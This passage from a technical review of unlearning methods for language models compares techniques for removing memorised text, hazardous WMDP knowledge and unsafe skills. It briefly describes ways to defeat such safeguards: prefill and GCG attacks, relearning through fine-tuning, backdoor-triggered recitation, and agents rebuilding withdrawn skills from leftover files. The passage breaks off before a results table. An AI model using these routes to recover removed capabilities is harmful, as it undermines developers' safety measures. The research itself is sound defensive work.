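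Gated Subspace Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so it isn't unlearning. Anyone with a copy of the model could skip the correction and get the passages back. Still, one pair of directions at one layer (the eighteenth of 32 in Pythia) was enough to interrupt a lot of recitation. Some sign of recitation is therefore readable from hidden states, as REPO requires.

However, hiding memorisation from a classifier may not be enough to stop recitation. Zhang and colleagues also tested LEACE, which hides a label from linear classifiers, on TinyMem, a suite of small models for studying memorisation. In arithmetic models that had memorised noisy sequences, LEACE cut recitation from 34.6% to zero, but accuracy fell from 97.0% to 74.1%. In language models, it cut recitation of noisy sequences only from 17.6% to 13.2%. It had no effect on sequences tied to a planted trigger, which the models still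 recited 100% of the time. Gated Subspace Steering cut recitation to zero in all these tests and kept arithmetic accuracy at 97.0%.

### Where memorised text sits

Testing removal on random strings planted in the training data may make it look easier than it is. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained small language models on 20,000 children's stories that appeared once and 100 that appeared 128 times. In a second version, they attached strings of random tokens to the repeated stories. After training, they used two existing methods to find the neurons responsible for the repeated text and switched those neurons off. One method worked very well on the random strings but poorly on the natural stories, and both did more damage to the model when the target was natural text.

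They attribute this to entanglement. A model can store a random string separately from its knowledge of English, but it seems to store a natural story partly by reusing what it knows about stories. They prove, for a simple linear model and under some assumptions, that gradient descent does not find a solution that keeps memorised data separate from general knowledge. SURE's scrambled images and the strings used to obtain the AUROC of 0.99 are both examples of the easier case. Results from natural text are therefore more relevant to a developer who wants to remove news articles.

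Ghosal and colleagues conclude that it is better to prepare for removal during training. They reserve some neurons in each layer as "memorisation sinks" and activate the same subset of them each time a given document appears. The document's details build up in that subset, with less interference from training on other documents, while the shared neurons learn general patterns.

Deleting the sinks after training closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and unseen stories, in models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights. The models' general performance was about as good as with ordinary training. The method doesn't help with existing models. It also requires the developer to recognise repeated documents in advance, though it still worked when up to 10% of the document labels were wrong.

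Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite result in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*. For each of several Pythia models, they estimated how much each weight had contributed to learning 64 natural-language sequences that the model was known to recite. Memorisation was spread through the network but strongest in the lower layers.

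They then set the most influential weights to zero. In Pythia-1B, zeroing as little as 0.002% of the weights stopped all recitation, and the smaller interventions raised the loss on other text by less than 0.1. In models of up to a billion weights, changing a single attention head could be enough.

The two results are easier to reconcile because the teams measured different things. Ghosal and colleagues measured the loss on whole stories, which stays low as long as the model retains much of their content. Eichin and colleagues counted exact reproductions of 32 tokens, so a single wrong token was enough to rule one out. Disabling a component that helps with recitation could bring that count to zero while leaving much of the text in the other weights.

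The exact count is also unreliable. Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce 10% to 20% of the sequences on a published list of memorised text, which they attribute to small numerical differences between computer set-ups. They also say the effects of their intervention on robustness and other predictions are unclear.

Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, show that exact reproduction isn't always a sign of memory. They divide recited sequences into those a model can guess and those it must recall. A model can guess an ending that follows mostly from the beginning, as in a numbered list or a repeated phrase. They trained small image-recognition networks on Pythia's attention patterns, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones, to sort sequences into guessed, recalled and not memorised. The networks reached an F1 score of at least 89% for every group.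 This score combines the share of a group's members that the classifier finds with the share of its picks for that group that are correct.

Sequences that a model can guess without having memorised them don't belong in a forget set. A model that never saw them would produce many of the same endings, and training a model to forget them would damage its ability to continue a pattern. A developer could screen them out by checking whether a model with less exposure to them produces the same endings.

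In the largest Pythia model, the attention patterns typical of guessing peaked at layer 6 of 36, while those typical of recall peaked at the last layer. Dentan and colleagues suggest that earlier studies linked memorisation to the lower layers because their samples contained many guessable sequences, such as code. That can't be the whole explanation, because Eichin and colleagues excluded code and repetitive text and still found the strongest effects in the lower layers. The two studies measured different things, so both may be right. The lower layers could hold much of what the model learned about a passage, and the upper layers could use it to complete the words. Dentan and colleagues looked only at attention and did not test their account by disabling layers.

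If this picture is right, placing REPO's discriminator at the last block would help stop recitation but would not remove the text. The discriminator would act where the model assembles the recalled words, so the information they depend on could survive in the lower layers, and brief fine-tuning might reconnect it to the output. In the toxicity experiments, REPO changed the middle and later blocks most, which adds to this concern. Attaching discriminators to the lower blocks as well would be worth testing, but for natural text those blocks probably also hold much of the general knowledge the model should keep.

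### Books and news

The available results on real books come from other methods that change representations. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used RMU and the circuit-breaker method of Zou and colleagues to remove knowledge of the Harry Potter novels. The forget text was either excerpts from the novels or a synthetic textbook about them, made of 20,000 sentences written by a language model. Success meant that the model scored close to 25% on four-option questions about the novels and kept its scores on general tests, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

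| Llama-3-8B | Harry Potter questions | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.6% | 75.3% | 63.8% |
| RMU, novel excerpts | 36.8% | 20.6% | 50.0% |
| RMU, synthetic textbook | 26.2% | 73.3% | 61.1% |
| Circuit breakers, novel excerpts | 31.6% | 75.4% | 59.5% |
| Circuit breakers, synthetic textbook | 25.5% | 75.6% | 60.3% |

Text *about* the novels worked better than excerpts from them. RMU with the excerpts also ruined the model's ability to do mathematics, perhaps because most sentences in a novel are ordinary English, so pushing their representations towards a random point disturbs other ordinary text too. The scores may somewhat overstate how well the methods work, since Zhu and colleagues chose each method's settings partly by its results on the same Harry Potter questions.

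These are good results for removing knowledge of a story, but a multiple-choice test can't show whether the model still recites a page when given its first lines, which is a copyright holder's main concern. The textbook's success makes this gap more important, because training on new sentences about a wizard school doesn't directly train the model to stop reciting the author's own sentences. A model can also stop reciting but keep much of the knowledge, as NPO's results on MUSE's news articles showed.

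Zhong, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Harmonizing Multi-Objective LLM Unlearning via Unified Domain Representation and Bidirectional Logit Distillation*, note that forget sets often consist of long passages, while retain sets may consist of questions and answers. A discriminator could separate the two by format alone. They rewrite all the data as questions and answers, though their own method trains on outputs and uses no discriminator.

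They tested this on MUSE's books with three training goals: forgetting the target, keeping neighbouring topics, and resisting prompts that start the model's answer for it. The gradients for these goals were almost unrelated with mixed formats, with cosine similarities of about 0.04 to 0.08, but pointed in much more similar directions with a single format.

The rewriting would remove a shortcut for REPO, but it also discards the exact wording that makes up a memorised sequence. Zhong and colleagues say they aim to remove concepts, not individual entries in the training data. They report that attacks which start the answer with a phrase such as "Sure, here are the detailed responses" succeeded as little as 16.0% of the time. Those attacks test whether the model will discuss a forbidden subject. To test for recitation, an attacker would have to give the model the beginning of a real passage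 and compare its continuation with the original.

News would be harder for REPO than data where the forget and retain sets differ in format. In MUSE's news portion, both sets contain news documents, so subject and style may do little to help the discriminator tell them apart. It would have to detect signs that the model was trained on a document, and if the retain articles were also in the training data, both sets would show those signs. Unseen articles from the same period would make a better comparison set, with the retain articles used only for the anchor.

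Before REPO, *Ethos* (2024) applied one method to both toxicity and memorised text. It starts from a task vector, the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning on unwanted text. Subtracting the whole vector can also remove useful knowledge, so Ethos splits it along the main directions of the original weights and subtracts only the parts that seem specific to the unwanted text. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) groups Ethos with methods that edit particular representations or parts of the weights.

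Ethos has no discriminator, so its use on both targets doesn't show that REPO would also work on both. The plain task vectors that Ethos refines were also unreliable on memorised text in the TinyMem comparison. They stopped recitation of noisy arithmetic sequences, though accuracy fell from 97.0% to 89.3%, but they only reduced recitation of noisy language sequences from 17.6% to 16.8%.

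## Hazardous knowledge

A developer could try REPO on hazardous knowledge without collecting any data, because the WMDP benchmark comes with a set of texts to forget and a set to keep. However, the two sets differ in many ways besides how dangerous they are.

### What WMDP measures

A public test on how to build a weapon would itself be dangerous, so each WMDP question instead covers a precursor, neighbour or component of hazardous knowledge, according to *The WMDP Benchmark*. The biology questions follow the steps of making a biological weapon, from planning to building and testing, and include the history of weapons programmes and methods for reconstructing viruses. The cybersecurity questions follow an attack from gathering information about a target to keeping control of a machine after breaking in. Researchers score a model by checking which of the letters A to D it gives the highest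 probability as the answer.

Some evidence suggests that this indirect approach works for biology. The benchmark's developers held back 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

The cybersecurity questions are less clearly a test of knowledge. In an early version of the benchmark, 1,090 of the 2,225 required a model to interpret assembly code, program functions or captured network traffic. *SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about the output of a short C program. A model has to work out the answer, which no document in the forget set contains.

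Hu and colleagues also searched the forget texts for a keyword from each question's correct answer, and found one for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions. Of the first five cybersecurity matches, which they read, only one reflected shared knowledge. Another matched "special" in an answer about Windows passwords with "specially" in a document about Android memory. They estimate that the forget texts contain the answers to 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions. Five examples are far too few for a precise figure, but a method that removed only what those texts cover would probably lower the score just slightly, and their own method lowered it by about 3 to 5 points. A fall to chance therefore suggests that a method has damaged the model's computing ability more broadly.

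### What a discriminator would learn from these texts

The forget texts for biology are the research papers that the question writers used. The cybersecurity texts are passages from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The benchmark's developers found these passages with search terms such as "firewall bypass" and kept the ones that a language model rated as very detailed about attacks. The retain texts are usually Wikipedia articles from WikiText, but *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) uses Wikidata, a database of general facts.

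A discriminator could tell a virology paper from an encyclopaedia article by citations, technical vocabulary or subject. For cybersecurity, it could just detect computer code. Training could then hide those features from the discriminator but leave the dangerous facts in the model.

The forerunner of RMU has no discriminator, but it used the same forget texts and WikiText, and its results show the effect this contrast can have. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after unlearning, with related subjects from the general test MMLU.

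| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5 → 29.3 | 76.3 → 30.9 |
| College biology | 65.3 → 64.6 | 88.2 → 81.9 |
| Virology | 52.4 → 22.9 | 56.6 → 27.7 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 42.9 → 24.9 | 45.8 → 29.2 |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 47.0 | 67.0 → 52.0 |
| Computer security | 63.0 → 50.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 |

Both models kept most of their accuracy on college biology but fell to chance, or close to it, on introductory virology. The method had removed harmless knowledge of virology along with the hazardous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* acknowledges this and suggests that future methods use its subject-specific retain texts.

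Those texts would remove some of the shortcuts. With biology papers in both sets, a discriminator could no longer rely on scientific style. But it could still tell the sets apart by topic, because the developers excluded papers that mentioned the hazardous topics from the biology retain set, and found the computing texts by searching for subjects such as databases and web development. To isolate the hazard, the retain set would need harmless writing on the same topics, such as a paper on viral genetics that wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. Matched pairs of harmful and benign requests, which researchers have built for unsafe skills, come closer to this.

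Forgetting also becomes harder when the retain texts match the forget texts more closely. In their study of RMU, Dang and colleagues found that the biology forget texts overlap with the subject-specific retain texts by an average of 20.8% for single tokens and 5.5% for pairs of tokens. They use this overlap to measure how difficult unlearning will be. *CLUE* (2025) reports that forgetting on WMDP's cybersecurity portion became less effective as the retain set covered more specific tasks, because more neurons were then important to both sets.

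*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) found the original texts difficult to use, especially for biology and for methods other than RMU. It therefore used a language model to turn the forget and retain texts into questions and answers, then mixed the retain questions equally with WikiText.

The choice of forget documents seems to matter less. Zhu and colleagues replaced the expert-selected texts with a synthetic textbook on each subject, an approach they also used for the Harry Potter novels. The textbooks worked almost as well as the expert selection and sometimes better. If newly written text on a subject works about as well as the papers used to write the questions, the methods probably act on the subject as a whole.

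### Why a fact has no offending word

Even with well-matched texts, REPO would have to find the dangerous knowledge in particular tokens. An insult is offensive in itself, but a fact links things that may each be harmless. To forget that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, for example, a model only needs to lose the connection between Curie and Warsaw, not what it knows about either.

Research on factual recall gives a rough picture of how a model makes that connection. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* summarises findings that the relevant information is concentrated at three positions: the subject, the object and the last token before the prediction. Information about the subject is strongest in the early layers, and information about the object in the early to middle layers. The last token is especially important in the middle to late layers.

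Suppose the model has to complete "Marie Curie was born in". On this account, the early layers add information about Curie to the hidden state at her name. Later layers carry the relevant part to the state at "in", and the output head turns that state into "Warsaw".

REPO's discriminator receives only the final block's states. The state at "Curie" is used to predict the next word, "was", so it may contain little about her birthplace even if a lower layer's state at the same token contains a lot. The discriminator is more likely to detect a difference at "in", where the model is about to produce the answer. But, as with memorised text, training could remove the difference from the final block's state there and leave the information in the lower layers.

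REPO also gives every token in a forget text the same label. Hu and colleagues lower the probability of only the tokens that were hardest for the model to predict, which tend to be names, dates and technical terms. They train the model to keep its original predictions elsewhere in the text. Selecting tokens this way would stop words such as "the" and "in" from diluting REPO's signal. But the name of a harmless laboratory strain can be as hard to predict as a dangerous detail, so this method would select informative tokens whether or not they were hazardous. As with memorised digits, the labels would also have to move back one position.

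### The same objective on two targets

The most direct comparison between hazardous knowledge and toxicity comes from Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (May 2026), who wrote *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*. They worked with four open models of seven to eight billion weights. For hazardous knowledge, they modified RMU so that it penalises only the angle between each forget state and the random direction $u$:

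$$L_F = \mathbb{E}_{x_F}\Big[\sum_t \big(1-\cos(h_\theta(t),\,u)\big)\Big], \qquad L_R = \mathbb{E}_{x_R}\Big[\sum_t \big(1-\cos(h_\theta(t),\,h_{\text{frozen}}(t))\big)\Big]$$

Here $h_\theta(t)$ is the state at token $t$ in the model being trained, and $h_{\text{frozen}}(t)$ is the original model's state. The total loss is $L_F + \alpha L_R$, where the procedure adjusts $\alpha$ during training. A cosine doesn't depend on the length of the target vector, so the researcher no longer has to choose that length, a setting that made RMU hard to use in deeper layers.

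When Atil and colleagues reused this objective for toxicity, toxicity fell by only 2–3%. They then designed a separate objective. At several layers of the frozen model, they trained a linear probe to recognise toxic text from the state at its last token. The new loss makes the trained model's states on toxic text perpendicular to the probe's direction $w_i$ at each chosen layer $i$:

$$L_F = \mathbb{E}_{x_F}\Big[\sum_{i\in I}\big(h^{i}_\theta(x_F[-1])\cdot w_i\big)^2\Big]$$

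Here, $x_F[-1]$ is the last token of the text. With nine layers spread across the network's depth, this objective lowered toxicity by 6–24%.

The probes help explain why a single direction was not enough. In Llama-3.1-8B, most pairs of probes from different layers had a cosine similarity below 0.5, with the lowest values in the early layers. The directions are still related, since two random directions in the model's 4,096-dimensional hidden states rarely have a cosine above 0.05, but they differ enough that removing toxicity along one layer's direction would leave much of it in place at another. Changing only one or two layers left toxicity close to its original level, while changing three or more reduced it further on average.

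To compare methods, Atil and colleagues combine forgetting and general ability in one score, called S-unlearning:

$$S = \bar U \cdot \bar R, \qquad \bar R = \frac{R-0.25}{0.75} \;\text{ (limited to between 0 and 1)}$$

$R$ is accuracy on MMLU, and $\bar R$ is that accuracy corrected for guessing, so it is zero for a model that guesses. For toxicity, $\bar U$ is one minus the toxicity score. For WMDP, $\bar U$ is based on accuracy corrected in the same way, and it rises as accuracy falls. A model that scores 62.5% on MMLU and 25% on WMDP would get 0.5. The table includes Adaptive RMU, a version of RMU by Dang and colleagues that scales the target to the length of the forget states.

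| Target and model | Original | RMU | Adaptive RMU | New objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **WMDP** | | | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| **Toxicity** | | | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
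| Olmo3-7B | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

Atil and colleagues don't discuss the two scores of 0.00. The WMDP factor in the formula could be zero only if the model answered practically every question correctly, so the only realistic cause is an MMLU factor of zero, which means that accuracy on MMLU fell to about 25% or lower. The new objective therefore destroyed Llama's general knowledge, at least as measured by MMLU, and Adaptive RMU did the same to Mistral.

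They don't say why this happened. For Llama, the automatic adjustment of $\alpha$ may be the cause. The procedure favours values that lower the total loss, and because $L_R$ is never negative, a smaller $\alpha$ always lowers the total. That could have left general knowledge with too little protection. This explanation doesn't apply to Mistral, because Adaptive RMU keeps $\alpha$ fixed.

These results show that an unlearning objective can't be assumed to work on both targets. They are weaker evidence about REPO, because the study included no adversarially trained discriminator. Both objectives push states relative to directions chosen before training, whereas REPO's discriminator is continually trained to detect whatever difference remains. It might therefore adapt to a target for which a fixed direction fails.

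The study also tested transfer in only one direction, from hazardous knowledge to toxicity, so it is unknown whether REPO, which already works on toxicity, would work on hazardous knowledge. It is also unclear whether the directions, layers or token positions made the difference between the two objectives. For example, the toxicity objective acts on the state at the last token, while Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues apply their discriminator at every token because toxic information might otherwise survive at particular positions.

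RMU's failure on toxicity may also depend on the data and settings. In the REPO experiments, RMU had a much larger effect on GPT-2 Medium's toxicity than Atil and colleagues found with their RMU-like objective.

### The case for changing representations

Hazardous knowledge has been one of the better targets for methods that act on hidden states. In the first WMDP experiments, the forerunner of RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score to 29.3% and left MMLU at 57.0%. SCRUB, which trains on output probabilities, lowered the biology score only to 45.2% and cut MMLU further, to 53.7%. LLMU, which also trains on outputs, did worse on both, with 59.5% on biology and 45.2% on MMLU.

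*The WMDP Benchmark* also tested whether the answers were still readable inside the model, by training linear probes on half the questions to pick the correct option from the hidden states. On the other half, the probes did only slightly better than guessing at every layer. This is encouraging for REPO, which aims to make information unreadable, although fine-tuning could still bring the knowledge back.

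Later studies give a more mixed picture. The table shows accuracy on Zephyr-7B, in per cent, from two papers published in 2026.

| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| *McKinney and colleagues* | | | |
| Original model | 64.3 | 44.7 | 58.4 |
| RMU | 30.4 | 27.1 | 57.5 |
| ELM | 29.8 | 27.3 | 56.7 |
| K-FADE | 30.1 | 27.7 | 57.2 |
| *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* | | | |
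| Original model | 64.5 | 44.5 | 60.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7 | 24.3 | 24.3 |
| NPO | 48.2 | 34.1 | 44.0 |
| RMU | 40.9 | 30.4 | 42.4 |
| UUE | 37.0 | 33.8 | 48.7 |

*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* introduces UUE. For each forget token, UUE finds the change to a hidden state that would make the original text more likely, then pushes the state the opposite way. It restricts these edits to directions that the retain text hardly uses. UUE beat NPO on every measure, while gradient ascent reduced the model to guessing on everything.

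UUE's advantage over RMU is less convincing. The same paper's rerun of RMU left MMLU at 42.4%. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) tested the model that RMU's developers released and measured 57.5%. Part of the gap may come from the MMLU subjects used, since the UUE experiments focused on those close to biology and computing. But the released model also had lower WMDP scores, so the rerun was probably poorly tuned. On the larger Yi-34B, UUE kept MMLU at 71.0%, but the WMDP biology score fell only to 45.2%.

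McKinney and colleagues provide the best evidence against a general advantage for representation methods. Their own method, K-FADE, trains only on outputs. It starts from the gradient that makes the forget text less likely and corrects it for side effects:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,G^{-1}\nabla L_F$$

The matrix $G$ estimates how strongly each small change to the weights would alter the model's predictions on retain text. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the changes that would alter those predictions most. After eight such steps, K-FADE matched RMU on WMDP to within the margin of error and scored almost the same on MMLU. It also changed the model's answers to 30,000 ordinary instructions less than RMU did, with an average KL divergence of 0.029 per token compared with 0.053. Methods that act on representations have clearly beaten simple output-based ones at removing hazardous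 knowledge, but a more careful output-based method can do as well by these measures.

RMU's success also doesn't show that REPO would succeed. Dang and colleagues analyse the case where RMU works perfectly and moves every forget state to nearly the same point. The next-token scores then depend mainly on that point and hardly at all on the text, so the model can't use the differences between questions. REPO doesn't require forget states to converge in this way, because matching the two groups of states can leave the differences between individual forget texts intact.

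Some variants of RMU, including its forerunner, add a large vector to each original state instead of replacing it. In principle this preserves the differences between states, but the added vector seems to obscure them.

### Nonsense and other side effects

Moving states so far from those of ordinary text can damage a model's answers. Dang and colleagues found that RMU lowered the highest token scores on WMDP questions, a sign that the model had become less confident, and they link this to wrong or nonsensical answers. The shift in states may also explain why RMU appears to resist attack. GCG, an attack that optimises the prompt, extracted an answer from the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, but after unlearning with RMU's forerunner, the model still produced gibberish after 2,500. Dang and colleagues argue that the attack gets no useful gradient because changing the prompt barely changes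 the state. The attack's failure is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge has gone.

Unlearned models can also respond to harmless requests with nonsense. McKinney and colleagues examined the ordinary instructions on which each model had changed most. RMU tended to produce gibberish in response to anything that mentioned viruses, hacking or cybersecurity. K-FADE did too, with more of the damage in cell biology, virology and genetics, so this fault is not unique to representation methods. ELM had fewer extreme failures but responded to simple C programs with irrelevant text. All three models stayed within two points of the original on MMLU, so much of this damage doesn't show up in average scores.

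Other side effects are harder to notice because the text remains fluent. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) replaced RMU's random direction with one that represents a concept, such as truthfulness or positive sentiment. They found the direction with a linear probe and trained the model to add it to the hidden states of WMDP's forget texts. On Zephyr-7B, adding the truthfulness direction lowered average WMDP accuracy from 54.4% to 28.2% and MMLU from 58.4% to 54.9%. It also raised accuracy on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness from 39.0% to 44.9%, although the forget texts were about biology and computing.

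The sentiment direction had a more worrying effect. The unlearned model correctly labelled 43.9% of negative sentences, down from 82.5%, and called 44.9% of them positive. A developer who checked only WMDP and MMLU would have missed this, because the model's scores of 26.5% and 54.8%, respectively, would have looked reasonable.

A random direction is much less likely to align with any particular concept. *Beyond forgetting* proves that, in $d$ dimensions, its cosine with a given concept direction stays within $\epsilon$ of zero with probability at least $1-2e^{-(d-1)\epsilon^2/2}$, provided $\epsilon$ is not too small. In 4,096 dimensions, the chance of a cosine beyond ±0.1 is less than three in a billion. Unlearning with a random direction still lowered accuracy on the negative sentences to 77.1%, so avoiding a concept direction did not prevent every side effect.

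REPO moves the model's states on hazardous text towards its states on the retain text. This should make gibberish less likely, as it did for toxicity, but the model could also pick up unwanted traits from the retain text. If the retain text is Wikipedia, a model asked about a virus might give a fluent, encyclopaedic answer that is wrong, which a student would find harder to spot than nonsense.

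## Unsafe skills

Unsafe skills differ from hazardous knowledge. A model can state a fact in a single answer, but it shows a skill by taking an action, reading the result and adjusting its plan, sometimes hundreds of times. Similarly, a programmer can know what a race condition is (a bug that appears only when two parts of a program run in an unlucky order) and still fail to find one in ten thousand lines of code.

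Skills also draw heavily on general abilities. Breaking into a computer system requires reading and writing code, using tools and recovering from mistakes, as does ordinary programming. Perhaps only a small part of the skill is specific to attacks, and a capable model that lost that part might work it out again from its remaining abilities. Deployed systems can also recover skills using information outside their weights. *OBLIVION* (Shan, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 88 cases in which a developer had withdrawn a skill from an agent (a model that acts through tools). Without any defence, the agent could rebuild the skill from leftover files, memories and tool descriptions in all 88.

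Multiple-choice tests such as WMDP measure little of this, because each question takes one step and the right answer is among the options. A more direct test puts a model in a simulated computer network and measures how far it gets through an attack. TechInformed reports that in one such test, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached step 17 on average, while the leading US models averaged 28.5. The later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so the gap in ability is probably wider than the difference in steps.

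Small changes in ability can have large effects over many steps. Suppose an attack takes 30 steps, and a model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others. It completes the attack with probability $p^{30}$. Lowering $p$ from 0.98 to 0.95 would cut that from 55% to 21%, though a multiple-choice score might barely move. But an attacker who can try ten times would still succeed at least once with probability

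$$1-(1-0.95^{30})^{10} \approx 91\%$$

Real steps are neither equally hard nor independent. Even so, a score for a skill means little without the number of attempts behind it.

### Telling skills apart inside a model

REPO could work on a skill only if the model's hidden states differ when it uses that skill. Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, looked for such differences with harmless skills: solving school mathematics problems from GSM8K, writing short Python functions from MBPP, and answering questions in seven languages. They found that the activity patterns of neurons in the MLP blocks differed between skills.

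However, few neurons are likely to serve only one skill. In Gemma-2B, Li and colleagues found two neurons that responded strongly to programming keywords and symbols, but also to numbers. An older method, which removes neurons outright, could delete mathematics and keep coding. When they used it to delete coding and keep mathematics, the model produced nonsense after losing only 0.01% of its neurons.

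They proposed two gentler methods. Neuron Adjust records each neuron's average activity and standard deviation on the skill to forget ($\mu_f$, $\sigma_f$) and on the skill to retain ($\mu_r$, $\sigma_r$). When a neuron's activity $v$ looks more typical of the forget skill, the method usually replaces it with a new value. Their formula simplifies to

$$v' = \mu_r - \sigma_r\,\frac{v-\mu_f}{\sigma_f}$$

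If a neuron's activity follows a bell curve, its new values have exactly the retain skill's distribution. This is a hand-built version of what REPO's discriminator is meant to achieve, applied to one neuron at a time. The minus sign also turns unusually high activity into unusually low activity. With a plus sign, the distributions would match just as well, but the neuron would still respond most to the same inputs as before, which is the weakness shown by the telephone example.

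Neuron Adjust worked well for removing English, Spanish or Hindi. Removing German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also caused significant losses in at least one other language.

The other method, Key Space Detection, considers all the neurons in a block together. Li and colleagues recorded their activity at the last token of each request and drew a box around the requests for one skill. A new request falls inside the box if, for every neuron $i$,

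$$\mu_i - \alpha\sigma_i < v_i < \mu_i + \alpha\sigma_i$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the neuron's average and standard deviation for that skill, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the box. In the last layer of Llama-3-8B, a box with $\alpha = 15$ held nearly all the mathematics requests. Between 15 and 20 it held all of them and no coding requests, and above 20 a few coding requests began to fall inside. During use, the method stops the model whenever its activity enters the box and prints a fixed message that the request is not valid.

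For most skills, this lowered performance on the target skill by more than 80% of its original level, while performance on other skills and MMLU fell by less than 10%. Li and colleagues ran each experiment three times and reported the best result, so the figures are somewhat better than a typical run would give.

Like Gated Subspace Steering, Key Space Detection leaves the weights unchanged, so it doesn't remove the skill. It is relevant to REPO because the two kinds of request are easy to tell apart by the model's internal activity, which is one of the conditions REPO requires.

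The separation is weaker evidence that the *skills* are easy to tell apart. The recordings come from the end of the request, before the model has begun to solve anything, and the two collections differ in form as well as skill, since one consists of word problems and the other asks for functions. A single neuron outside its range is enough to put a request outside the box, so the separation could depend on very few neurons. A model trained against a discriminator might hide those few differences and still write good Python.

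Li and colleagues say that removing one skill while keeping another that depends heavily on it would need a finer analysis. This applies to most unsafe skills, because skills worth keeping depend heavily on them.

### Removing coding while keeping mathematics

In *Reveal and Release*, Xie, Teng and colleagues (2025) did change the weights. They wanted Llama-3-8B-Instruct to lose the ability to write code but still be able to solve mathematics problems. They chose these two skills because they activate overlapping neurons.

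The forget data came from the model itself. An automatic search found instructions that made it write varied, working solutions to MBPP tasks, which produced 1,009 examples, compared with 374 in the original collection. Xie and colleagues then trained a small set of added weights on these examples and *subtracted* it from the model. To repair the damage, they trained a second set on GSM8K problems and added it, then subtracted a further coding set:

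$$\Phi = \Phi_0 - \mu_0\Delta_{\text{code}} + \lambda\,\Delta_{\text{maths}} - \mu_1\Delta'_{\text{code}}$$

$\Phi_0$ is the original model, each $\Delta$ is a set of added weights, and $\mu_0$, $\lambda$ and $\mu_1$ set how much of each to use. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt. MBPP+ checks the same kind of function with 35 times as many tests.

| Method | MBPP | MBPP+ | GSM8K mathematics |
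|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.3 | 56.6 | 74.4 |
| RMU | 20.6 | 15.9 | 74.6 |
| Ext-Sub | 6.6 | 5.0 | 55.3 |
| One subtraction, original solutions | 1.9 | 1.3 | 65.2 |
| *Reveal and Release* | 0.3 | 0.0 | 65.1 |

The method reduced success on these coding tests to almost zero. The model also lost about nine percentage points in mathematics, far more than the 1.3-point margin of error, although Xie and colleagues describe the result as precise forgetting that doesn't sacrifice unrelated skills. A single subtraction, trained on the original solutions, did almost as well at removing the coding skill and preserving mathematics, so the self-generated data and extra rounds seem to have added little in this experiment.

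RMU's result is more encouraging for methods that act on hidden states, because RMU removed about 70% of the coding ability without any measurable loss in mathematics. In the same study, however, RMU lowered the average toxicity score on difficult prompts only from 0.731 to 0.701. Atil and colleagues similarly found that an RMU-like objective hardly affected toxicity.

These figures don't show that the model lost all its programming skill. MBPP covers short Python functions, and the experiment did not test other programming languages, finding bugs or working on a large project. The test of retained skills was also lenient, because the maths examples used for repair came from the same collection as the maths test. The main results don't include a relearning test either. A model that kept the skill but stopped answering in working Python would get the same scores, and a few examples might be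 enough to reverse the change.

Separating mathematics from coding is also easier than separating the skill of attacking software from the skill of writing or defending it, which is the separation a developer would care about.

### One skill with harmful and legitimate uses

*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, October 2026) addresses this harder case. It uses 2,595 pairs of requests from a benchmark called ConceptGuard, with 2,076 for training and 519 for testing. Each pair consists of a hazardous request and a benign one from the same field.

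The method first works out which directions in the model's internal activity the benign requests use, then forbids training from affecting them. For one layer with weights $W$, it takes the incoming vectors $h_t$ at all $N$ tokens of the benign requests and computes

$$K = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t h_t h_t^\top, \qquad P = I - V_r V_r^\top, \qquad W' = W + \Delta W\,P$$

The columns of $V_r$ are the main directions of $K$, enough to account for 95% of the benign activity. Multiplying a vector by $P$ removes its components along those directions. If a vector $h$ lies entirely in their span, $Ph = 0$, so $W'h = Wh$ and the edit has no effect. Ordinary benign vectors lie mostly in that span, so the edit acts on at most 5% of their squared length on average.

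Protecting the benign requests still left room for unlearning. In the layers that Ronchetti edited, the attention outputs in the last quarter of each model, the protected directions took up only 8% of the dimensions on average. Training then lowered the probability that the models assigned to 800 passages from WMDP's cybersecurity forget texts. The hazardous halves of the pairs were used only for testing.

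The table shows percentages before and after unlearning. "Harmful compliance" is the share of hazardous test requests that the model agreed to answer.

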